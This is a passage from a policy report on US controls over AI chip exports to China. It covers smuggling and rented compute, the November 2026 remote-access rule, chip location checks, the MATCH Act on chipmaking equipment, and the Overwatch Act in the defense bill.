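| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | At least 16,000 |
| Prosecutors, servers allegedly sent on to China | One alleged scheme | $510 million | 12,000 |
| Prosecutors, all servers in the scheme | One alleged scheme | $2.5 billion | 57,000 |

These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. The lowest seems unlikely to reflect a typical year, because a single alleged scheme may have supplied more than 10,000 chips.

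A 50% markup on a B200 server implies a US price of about $326,000, so the Chinese buyer paid about $163,000 extra, or $20,000 per chip. An intermediary who sold 1,000 servers at that markup could make $163 million before expenses. The markup was still smaller than the one Russia paid for ordinary chips, which suggests that smuggled B200s were not especially scarce in mid-2025.

Prices have since risen. By late October 2026, even a server with eight of the older H200s cost more than $800,000 in mainland China. At the top US price of $34,000 each, the chips alone would cost $272,000. The difference overstates the markup, because the server price includes other parts and memory has become more expensive everywhere.

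### Renting instead of buying

Renting gives a Chinese company the same computing power without moving the chip. The company sends its data and software to a data center in a country such as Malaysia and gets back a trained model. It avoids the smuggler's markup and can get technical support from the manufacturer. It can also use Blackwell chips, which the US government does not license for China.

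American law largely allowed this because the Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and transfers of goods. An engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Jakarta moves no goods, and BIS had long treated rented computing as a service. But in May 2025, BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence.

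In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the servers containing them for about $100 million. The arrangement could be legal even though INF Tech could not have imported the same chips.

It is hard to tell how much computing Chinese companies rent in total, because cloud companies rarely disclose who uses their chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rules could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. If Nvidia earns $40,000 per chip, that lost revenue would equal 1.1 million to 1.55 million chips, about ten times the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

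The forecast is an indirect measure because it covers future sales, and some of the lost revenue could come from new license requirements for data centers with no Chinese customers. Technopolis News also reported critics' claim that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China, and that the company's Singapore subsidiary took in $104 billion in 2025. The Singapore figure is weak evidence of either route, because Nvidia has long said customers use Singapore to centralize invoices for products that go elsewhere. Still, renting is probably the larger route, since it has been legal and a tenant can use thousands of chips under one contract.

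Supporters of allowing rentals argue that renting keeps the chips within reach of American pressure. A cloud provider can end a customer's contract, while BIS can't recover a chip from Shenzhen. The provider can also report who its customers are, which gives Washington some of the information that Farrell and Newman associated with control of a hub. But a Chinese company that has trained a model and downloaded the weights will still have the model after its access is cut off.

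Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, named both smuggling and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). More investigators could reduce smuggling but could not stop legal remote rentals.

### What the November 2026 rule bars

BIS announced its remote-access rule on November 15, 2026, and put it into force on November 19. The rule restricts rented computing by controlling chip exports. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Like the 2023 rules, it also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

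Compute is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, Morrison Foerster explained. In chips, the threshold is fairly low:

| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would have a combined TPP of about 83 million if each matched the B200, nearly seven times the threshold. An operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS adds together the TPP of data centers that share work over a network.

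The threshold still leaves room for some serious work. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.788 million hours of computing on H800s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H800. A company that rented 757 H200s, one fewer than the number that exceeds the threshold, would need about five months:

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}}{757 \text{ chips} \times 24 \text{ hours}} \approx 153 \text{ days}$$

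DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 chips in about two months. The rule therefore makes it slow to train a model of that size on rented chips and impractical to train a much larger one.

The rule also applies when a data center changes tenants. If an operator imports chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to Alibaba, it may need a license for the new use. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts some commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user.

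Operators also face legal uncertainty about past rentals. BIS asserted in the rule that earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been illegal, at least in the circumstances it described. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier deals "contestable." A data center that rented to Chinese companies on the earlier understanding that this was legal could now face an investigation.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This was unusual. At the time, senior White House officials were discussing whether to remove Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS. Lawmakers had criticized him for not adding dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List.

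Before the release, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected the scandal to bring tighter rules. Rented capacity is harder to stockpile than chips, though, because the provider can lose permission to supply it.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control rented computing directly. It would add remote access by certain foreign users to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers.

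The bill would give the restrictions a stronger legal basis. The November rule depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer, so its basis is weakest when the chips stay where they are and only the customer renting them changes. It also appears to leave out data centers in the United States, since an operator in Virginia that buys chips from an American supplier exports nothing. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for a Chinese company's access in either case.

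The bill would give BIS a power without requiring the agency to use it in a particular way. A future administration could set the threshold anywhere from ten chips to ten million, or exempt whole industries. Cloud companies might also have to learn much more about their customers, because a small foreign firm could be renting on behalf of someone else.

### How a location check works

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, addresses smuggling. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, every covered chip have a way to verify its location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorized place or tampered with it. The House's final text of the annual defense bill included a version of the act by December 9, 2026, according to The Business Times' *New export controls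 put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number over the internet and timing the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the signature shows which chip answered. The chip doesn't need a satellite receiver, which would work badly inside a metal building anyway.

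Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server, in kilometers, can be no more than:

$$d \le \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t$$

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets an answer from one of them in 3 milliseconds. That chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back.

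A slow response proves much less than a fast one. Cables don't run in straight lines, and networks add delays, so a chip in Johor might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to respond. Someone hiding a chip can add delay but can't make light travel faster. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near a server, but poor at finding chips that aren't. It also needs servers close to the data centers, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers of uncertainty, which would be a problem near a border, as in northern Vietnam.

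A smuggler could disconnect a chip so that it doesn't answer the check. A missing answer wouldn't prove smuggling, since a lawful owner may keep its machines off the internet for security, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look first. A dummy server couldn't answer the check either, because it wouldn't contain the key needed to sign the answer.

Location checks would not stop rentals, because a chip in Johor passes the check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. If smuggling becomes harder, Chinese companies will have more reason to rent, so the Chip Security Act would make export controls depend more on the remote-access rules.

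### Security, privacy and who does the checking

Nvidia has already built software that can estimate where its chips are. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose to install the software to monitor their chips, and that it could estimate location from communication delays. The service, which became Fleet Intelligence, also reports data such as errors and energy use. Because it is optional, it does little to catch buyers who want to hide where their chips are. It would help enforce export controls only if sellers made it a condition of supply, as some in Washington want for foreign cloud companies.

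Nvidia has objected to going much further. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should not have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers could exploit any control built into the hardware. This objection is strong against a remote shutdown, since an attacker who took control of it could disable hospitals or banks, but weaker against a check that only signs a number and measures a delay. Even with such a check, a software flaw could let an intruder in, and a stolen key could let another machine impersonate the chip.

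The privacy objection is that regular checks could show an American supplier where a company keeps its computers and when it moves them, which a foreign government may not want. The supplier would learn less if the system reported only whether a chip was in an approved country, or if an independent auditor ran it. But China's regulator had already questioned Nvidia about tracking in 2025, and a legal requirement would give Huawei an argument to use with buyers outside China.

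BIS would still have to act on the results, and its capacity abroad is small. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. A list of chips that had not responded could help an officer decide which sites to visit, but the officer could not inspect hundreds of data centers.

Companies' own compliance staff therefore do much of the screening, and trade sometimes continues despite their warnings. Super Micro blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw allegedly kept arranging purchases and pressed for faster reviews from compliance staff who had raised concerns, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). In July, a month after Nvidia also cut off Megaspeed, he allegedly urged Shao to order 256 more servers.

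The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, but prosecutors did not publicly tie the company to smuggling until December 2026. In that time Nvidia released new generations of chips, and any servers that reached China could have been training models for more than a year.

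## The MATCH Act and the machines that make chips

The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines to limit the chips that China makes for itself, which checks on smuggling and rentals don't affect. But two of the most important suppliers, one Dutch and one Japanese, follow somewhat looser rules. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American rules. It was in the House's final text of the defense bill on December 9, 2026, but had not yet become law.

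A ban on chips takes effect with the next shipment, but a ban on machines changes little at first because factories keep the ones they have, and a well-maintained machine can run for decades. The effect grows as factories fail to expand and cannot buy the machines needed for new chip designs. But blocking a shipment of 10,000 Nvidia chips leaves China with 10,000 fewer chips, while blocking a lithography machine deprives China of all the chips that machine would have printed over its lifetime.

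The delay also gives buyers time to stock up. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the main foreign suppliers in 2024, or 39% of those suppliers' revenue, according to the House Select Committee, as reported in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Many of those machines will still be working in the 2030s.

### Printing, coating and etching

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each one, it deposits a thin film, covers the film with light-sensitive material, prints a pattern on that material with light, and etches away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed. ASML makes the machines that print the patterns. Tokyo Electron makes machines for the other three steps, and competes with the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials.

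The finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depend on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can focus:

$$\text{narrowest line} \approx 0.25 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{NA}}$$

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, which gives a resolution limit of about 10 nanometers. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometers.

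China cannot buy EUV machines. Its immersion machines have come mainly from ASML, with some from Japan's Nikon, according to Digital Today. SMIC, China's largest foundry, gets below the 36-nanometer limit by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the last to within a few nanometers, so the method is slow and produces more faulty chips. The extra passes also mean that SMIC needs more immersion machines than a foundry with EUV to make the same number of advanced chips.

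These machines need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Suppose a factory has ten immersion machines that each handle 250 wafers an hour, and each finished wafer needs 50 passes. The factory can finish 1,080 wafers a day if the machines run 90% of the time, but only 720 if poor maintenance cuts that to 60%. Restrictions on servicing can therefore reduce output from machines that China already owns, so they take effect much faster than restrictions on sales.

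### The gaps left in 2023

The October 2022 rules stopped American companies from supplying or servicing equipment at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Washington then persuaded its two main partners, Japan and the Netherlands, to add their own controls. Since July 2023, Japan has required licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment to most countries, including China. In September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring licenses to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models.

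Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government copied the American restrictions on servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, including machines they could no longer sell there, while Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA cannot. ChinaTalk reported that such work can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income. That figure seems too high for ASML in 2026, because the company expects all of its Chinese business, including machine sales, to make up about 20% of its revenue.

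A rule that applies only to plants that make advanced chips also leaves a gap, because a company can order a machine for an older plant and move it later. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reported that lawmakers wanted to close this gap by controlling sales to whole companies.

American toolmakers complain that they had to give up sales while their foreign competitors did not. The same remedy would address both their complaint and the security concern, which helps explain why the bill has support from both parties. ChinaTalk noted that BIS had not substantially updated its own equipment controls since December 2024, which strengthens the case for the bill.

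### What the bill covers

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the bill on April 2, 2026. The full name is in the title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). That text covers equipment that no country of concern made in high volume, at a quality comparable to the market leader's, on the day the bill became law. Officials would decide which machines meet this test, but four kinds are covered whatever they decide:

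- immersion DUV lithography machines
- tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the stacked layers of high-bandwidth memory
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and are useful for making flash memory
- tools that deposit cobalt, a metal used in a chip's finest wiring

Two of the four are mainly about memory, so the MATCH Act would restrict China's ability to make its own high-bandwidth memory, two years after BIS restricted imports of it.

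Anything that already needed a license for all of China would stay controlled. The Commerce Department suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal, but it would no longer be able to drop these controls that way. ChinaTalk described the resulting policy as nearly permanent, but the House text would have expired after five years.

The bill would also block almost everything made with American technology from reaching "covered facilities." These include plants in China that make advanced chips and any plant that SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or have owned. They also include the plants of Chinese toolmakers, so the bill would cut off parts for the companies trying to replace ASML and Tokyo Electron. Foreign companies' existing factories in China are exempt.

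### 150 days to agree

The bill would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories, and 150 days to get allied supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward its own rules. If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, for example, that deadline would be May 19, 2027, or August 17 with the full extension.

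If a country had not aligned by then, the United States would have to apply the controls to that country's companies itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines or restrict what foreign firms may do with essential American components. Component restrictions would give it strong leverage over ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in California for ASML's DUV machines.

The House text would extend US jurisdiction to foreign products with any American content, rather than applying the usual 25% threshold. It would also cover any product containing even one chip presumed to have been made with American software or equipment, which includes nearly every modern machine.

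The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts introduced on April 13, has the same deadline but is more diplomatic. It describes a negotiated agreement as "the best and most sustainable path," and officials would be asked to consider incentives for allies. Before imposing controls on a country's companies, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with that country and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch might find it hard to certify either that they had complied or that talks had failed. Under the House version, officials would only have to list the countries that had fallen short.

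### From refusal to a license

Both versions of the MATCH Act, as introduced, required a license to service equipment at a covered facility, with a policy of refusing it. News reports often describe this as a ban on servicing, and in practice it would have been close to one, because the House version defined servicing to include remote diagnostics, software updates, training and even advice on maintenance.

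The terms softened within two weeks. Freifeld reported on April 16 that Baumgartner was offering a narrower substitute after the first version alarmed the industry:

| Issue | House bill, April 2 | Substitute, mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | Barred from nearly all factories in China | Countrywide restriction kept |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Barred from nearly all factories in China | New countrywide restriction dropped |
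| Servicing at covered facilities | License required, with a policy of denial | License required, without a policy of denial |
| Sales to named chipmakers | Barred at all plants of five companies and their affiliates | Barred at plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that cannot receive American tools |

Tom's Hardware reported that dropping the etching restriction was partly cosmetic, since existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from getting those tools. The last row may matter more, because if foreign companies can still sell to SMIC's other plants, SMIC may be able to order equipment for an older factory and then move it to a restricted one.

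The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the negotiated terms still gave allies 150 days and required companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China.

A license requirement leaves the result to whoever runs the Commerce Department. Officials could refuse every application, approve routine repairs but refuse upgrades, or approve nearly everything. If they approved nearly everything, ASML would keep its business in China while Lam Research remained shut out, which is the imbalance the bill was supposed to fix. Washington would still learn which Chinese factories run which machines and how often the machines break down.

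### The Hague, ASML and Beijing respond

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in November and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). His trade minister had already told parliament that countries should be responsible for their own export controls, according to a summary on ChinaTalk's site. The Dutch objection is therefore partly about who sets Dutch export controls, and a government could agree that SMIC should not get better machines but still reject an American deadline.

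ASML declined to comment on the April substitute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which drew on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. If ASML's annual revenue is $45 billion and China provides 20% of it, $9 billion would be its entire Chinese business. The actual loss should be smaller if Washington licenses some servicing, and ASML can probably sell some of the new machines elsewhere. It cannot move the servicing work, because the machines it services are already in China.

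Japan has more companies at stake. Besides Tokyo Electron, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron already faces Chinese alternatives to some of its products, so a customer it loses may not come back.

ChinaTalk compared the threat to allies with a 1982 dispute, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. But ChinaTalk expected allies to be less defiant this time. They have negotiated over chip equipment for years and have tacitly let Washington use its foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH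 Act threatens the income of particular companies.

The comparison also leaves out ASML's greater dependence on new American parts. A European pipeline contractor could finish much of its work without them, but ASML would struggle to build its next machine. The Dutch government could order ASML to keep servicing China, but it could not make an American supplier ship to ASML.

China's commerce ministry warned that the American bills would "severely disrupt" global chip supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade." Beijing could also retaliate against toolmakers by restricting supplies of the rare earths in their magnets. ChinaTalk suggested that Beijing might react less sharply to a law than to a presidential order, because Trump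 could say that Congress had forced him to act. That is plausible if the law leaves him little choice, but a discretionary licensing system for repairs gives Beijing something to bargain over.

### Could Chinese factories keep the machines running?

Some experts told ChinaTalk that advanced equipment in China would stop working within a year if foreign servicing ended. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast went further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips." That is too strong for the near future, since China already has a large stock of machines and also makes many simpler chips that don't need the best machines.

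ChinaTalk itself was more skeptical of a quick collapse. Most engineers who service the machines are Chinese and were hired in China. If their employers had to leave, chipmakers could offer them higher pay to stay. Only some specialized jobs require staff from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

Replacing parts is a harder problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers of replacements are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a substitute, and unauthorized copies of parts are common in the industry. But a factory can't be sure that a copied part will stay as precise as the original, and small errors matter more when SMIC has to line up several exposures. Factories would probably lose output and quality gradually rather than stop suddenly, at least until a part fails that nobody in China can replace.

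### How many AI chips China can make

The equipment controls matter for AI mainly because of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes, and SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies that work. Partly for that reason, the Institute for Progress gives a wide range for 2025, estimating that China made between 1 and 4 percent as many AI chips as America. Counting finished Ascends can also overstate SMIC's production, because some contain dies that TSMC made for an intermediary before its link to Huawei came to light in 2024.

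Yield matters a great deal because Huawei builds each Ascend 910C from two large dies. Suppose a wafer has room for 80 dies. At a yield of 40%, it provides 32 good dies, enough for 16 chips. If SMIC raised its yield to 80%, the same wafer would provide enough for 32 chips, doubling output without any new machines. Equipment controls can slow this improvement by denying SMIC better machines and expert help, but they can't prevent it.

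Memory sets a separate limit. If SMIC made dies for 800,000 Ascends but Huawei had high-bandwidth memory for only 300,000, Huawei could finish only 300,000, and improving SMIC's yield would not raise that number. CXMT is trying to make this memory in China. Until it can do so in volume, Huawei depends on existing stocks and whatever it can obtain by evading the export controls. The three foreign makers cannot make enough even for their legal customers.

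The gap with Nvidia is very large. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. At $40,000 per chip, that is about 2.2 million chips, and if each matched a B200, Huawei would have to make this many 910Cs to provide the same total processing performance:

$$\frac{2{,}225{,}000 \times 36{,}000}{12{,}032} \approx 6.7 \text{ million}$$

This figure is rough and probably too high, because part of the revenue came from networking equipment. Even half of it would mean more than 3 million Ascends in three months.

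### Which models use Chinese chips

Chinese developers have found it easier to run models on domestic chips than to train models on them. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend chips for inference.

Training on Huawei's chips is possible, though. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Huawei's result is weaker evidence of a general shift than Zhipu's, because Huawei has the engineers who designed the chips and a commercial reason to use them. Beijing's decision in the summer of 2026 to let companies buy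 some H200s for training suggests that officials still saw a gap in China's training hardware.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

The main argument against equipment controls is that they create the competitors they are meant to hold back. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from Tokyo Electron has little reason to try an unproven local machine. Once controls block those purchases, the local toolmaker gains a customer and a chance to find and fix faults in a working factory, which it could not easily get otherwise.

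There is plenty of evidence that China is trying to build up its chip industry. The House bill alone lists ten equipment companies, including China's NAURA and AMEC, as important to China's advanced chipmaking. But China was subsidizing the industry for years before October 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of that effort. Spending on a machine is also weak evidence that a factory can use it to make good chips at a reasonable cost.

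China's ability to replace foreign machines varies by type. ChinaTalk judged that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers. It also judged that China could not make enough of them quickly to replace Tokyo Electron's. It found no comparable Chinese substitute for ASML's lithography machines, and thought losing them might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of foreign equipment in 2024, which suggests that local suppliers were still far from meeting demand two years into the controls.

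China's AI chip production could grow quickly and still be far below America's. If China made five times as many AI chips as in 2025 while American production doubled, its output would rise from 1–4 percent of America's to 2.5–10 percent. Supporters of controls could point to the remaining gap and opponents to the fivefold growth, but neither figure would show how many chips China would have made without the controls.

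The bill's restrictions on Chinese toolmakers are meant to get around the problem. The House text would cut off their supply of foreign parts, much as the embargo on Russia cut off its chipmakers from Western tools. The effect should be weaker in China, which has far more suppliers than Russia. It should be strongest for lithography, where the parts are hardest to copy.

The test of which machines to control also makes sense in principle, because banning a machine that China can already make in quantity costs allied companies sales and denies China little. But the House text applies the test as of the day the bill becomes law. If Chinese etching tools caught up in 2028, Tokyo Electron could remain shut out of a market that its Chinese competitors were already supplying.

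## The 2026 defense bill and the Overwatch Act

The Overwatch Act would write much of Washington's current policy on AI chips into law. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department would also have to certify to Congress that exports of weaker chips, such as the H200, won't harm American supply. Negotiators dropped a related measure, Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, from the annual defense bill in December 2025. A year later, they included the Overwatch Act in the final text of the next defense bill, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, 2026.

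The act had not become law by December 9. The House could vote on the text that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), but the Senate would still have to pass it and President Trump would have to sign it. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Mast's answer to the H200 sales

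Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. That version would have canceled every existing license to sell advanced data-center chips to China, Russia and four other countries. If it had passed after Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, it would have voided permission to buy up to a million chips, minus any Nvidia had already delivered.

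Commerce would then have had to refuse every new application until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on foreign access to chips. The bill set no deadline for the strategy. The administration could have ended the freeze within weeks by writing a short one, or kept it in place by never finishing one.

The strategy had to include a judgment by the Director of National Intelligence on whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if its companies could buy American chips. Supporters and opponents of the H200 sales disagree mainly on this question, and neither side has had an official answer to cite.

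Once the freeze ended, Commerce could have approved a sale only after giving two congressional committees 30 days' notice. It would have had to send them the application, name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the buyer would not help China's military, intelligence or surveillance agencies. It would also have had to make two certifications about supply and computing power that were nearly impossible to make honestly in 2026.

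One condition an official had to certify was that chips and their main components, including high-bandwidth memory, were plentiful enough to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers. Memory was too scarce that year for an official to certify this truthfully, even for H200s already in a warehouse. The GAIN AI Act's test was easier to pass because it counted a shortage only if the seller had fallen behind on American orders.

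The other test was that the sale would not hurt America's lead over China in total installed computing power. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio of 10 to 1. If China buys one more unit, the ratio falls to about 9.1 to 1. Read literally, the test rules out every sale, unless an official can argue that the buyer would otherwise have got as much compute from Huawei.

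### Thirty days to block a sale

Mast's bill would also have let Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution during the 30-day notice period. In the Senate, the resolution would have followed the procedure for arms sales, which lets a senator force a vote if the committee doesn't act and requires only a simple majority. In the House, the resolution would have had priority on the floor only after Mast's committee approved it.

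A president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The resolution also had to become law within the 30 days. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, so he could use more than a third of that period before Congress began an override.

The history of arms sales suggests that Congress would rarely block a chip sale. Congress has had the power to block arms sales for decades but has never stopped one with a resolution. In 2019, both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. However, presidents have delayed or changed arms sales after committee leaders objected. The main effect of a review period for chips would probably also be to delay or change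 sales, since an administration would have to defend each buyer by name before the chips shipped.

### Banks's version

Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the cancellation of existing licenses, the freeze and the notice to committees, with a longer, 60-day notice period during the summer recess. It dropped the joint resolution and softened the supply test. Commerce had to certify only that the sale itself would not reduce Americans' access to chips and memory, a test that H200s already in a warehouse could have passed.

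In exchange, Banks's bill was much stricter on the best chips. Mast's bill would have let Commerce license a Blackwell on the same terms as an H200. Banks's bill would have required Commerce to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip. That category included any data-center processor with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the limit BIS had set in January.

Two further tests would have stopped Nvidia from designing chips to get around that limit, as it did with the H20. A B200 with one die instead of two would have a TPP of 18,000. But the bill also barred chips with a performance density of 21 or more, and this chip's density would be 22.5 (18,000 divided by about 800 square millimeters). The H200's density is about 19, so it would still have qualified for a license.

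The other test applied BIS's older and much lower thresholds, starting at a TPP of 4,800, to any chip first sold after January 1, 2026. If Nvidia released a data-center chip in 2027 that was only as fast as the H200, the bill would have barred it from China. The H200 and AMD's MI325X would have remained the best chips that Chinese companies could legally buy, however far American chips advanced, and the B300 already has 3.4 times the H200's TPP.

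| | Mast's bill, December 2025 | Banks's bill, April 2026 | Banks's summary of the final text, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Same terms as the H200 | Barred | Barred for at least 18 months |
| Weaker chips, such as the H200 | Certifications and 30 days' notice to Congress | Certifications and 30 or 60 days' notice | Certifications to Congress |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Canceled | Not mentioned |
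| Freeze on new licenses | Until 14 days after a strategy | Until 14 days after a strategy | Strategy required, but no freeze mentioned |
| Resolution to block a sale | Yes, with fast-track rules | No | Not mentioned |

### What reached the final text

The last column comes from a statement by Banks's office that WBIW, an Indiana radio station, published on December 9. According to the statement, Commerce would have to certify that exports of weaker chips won't undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. These conditions closely follow the January rule. The main change is that Commerce would certify to Congress, whereas under the rule Nvidia certifies to BIS. Commerce would still have to rely on Nvidia's figures for much of this, but Congress could call an official to explain a certification that turned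 out to be wrong.

The statement doesn't mention a power for Congress to block a license by resolution. Reuters described the measure as giving Congress "power over advanced chip exports," which could mean a vote or just the certifications. If only the certifications survived, Congress would learn more about each sale but could stop one only by passing an ordinary law.

The final text appears to go further on remote access than either earlier bill. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would require Commerce to impose licensing. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would only have allowed the department to do so. A mandate would also give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis. How much it restricts would depend on the threshold and exemptions, which Commerce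 would choose unless the law set them.

The 18-month ban changes little at first, because BIS already refuses Blackwell sales to China. It matters if a president wants to reverse that policy. The April bill had no end date, but it let BIS start redefining the barred chips 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy. Lawmakers cut the ban from two years to 18 months in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks's office reposted. If Trump signed the bill on December 20, 2026, and the ban began that day, an 18-month ban would end in June 2028 and a two-year ban in December 2028. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the shorter ban would give him about seven months to approve Blackwell sales instead of one.

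### From a committee vote to the final text

Mast's committee approved his bill in January 2026 with support from both parties, despite opposition from within the White House. The bill had then advanced further than the GAIN AI Act had in the House, where a similar measure never reached a floor vote.

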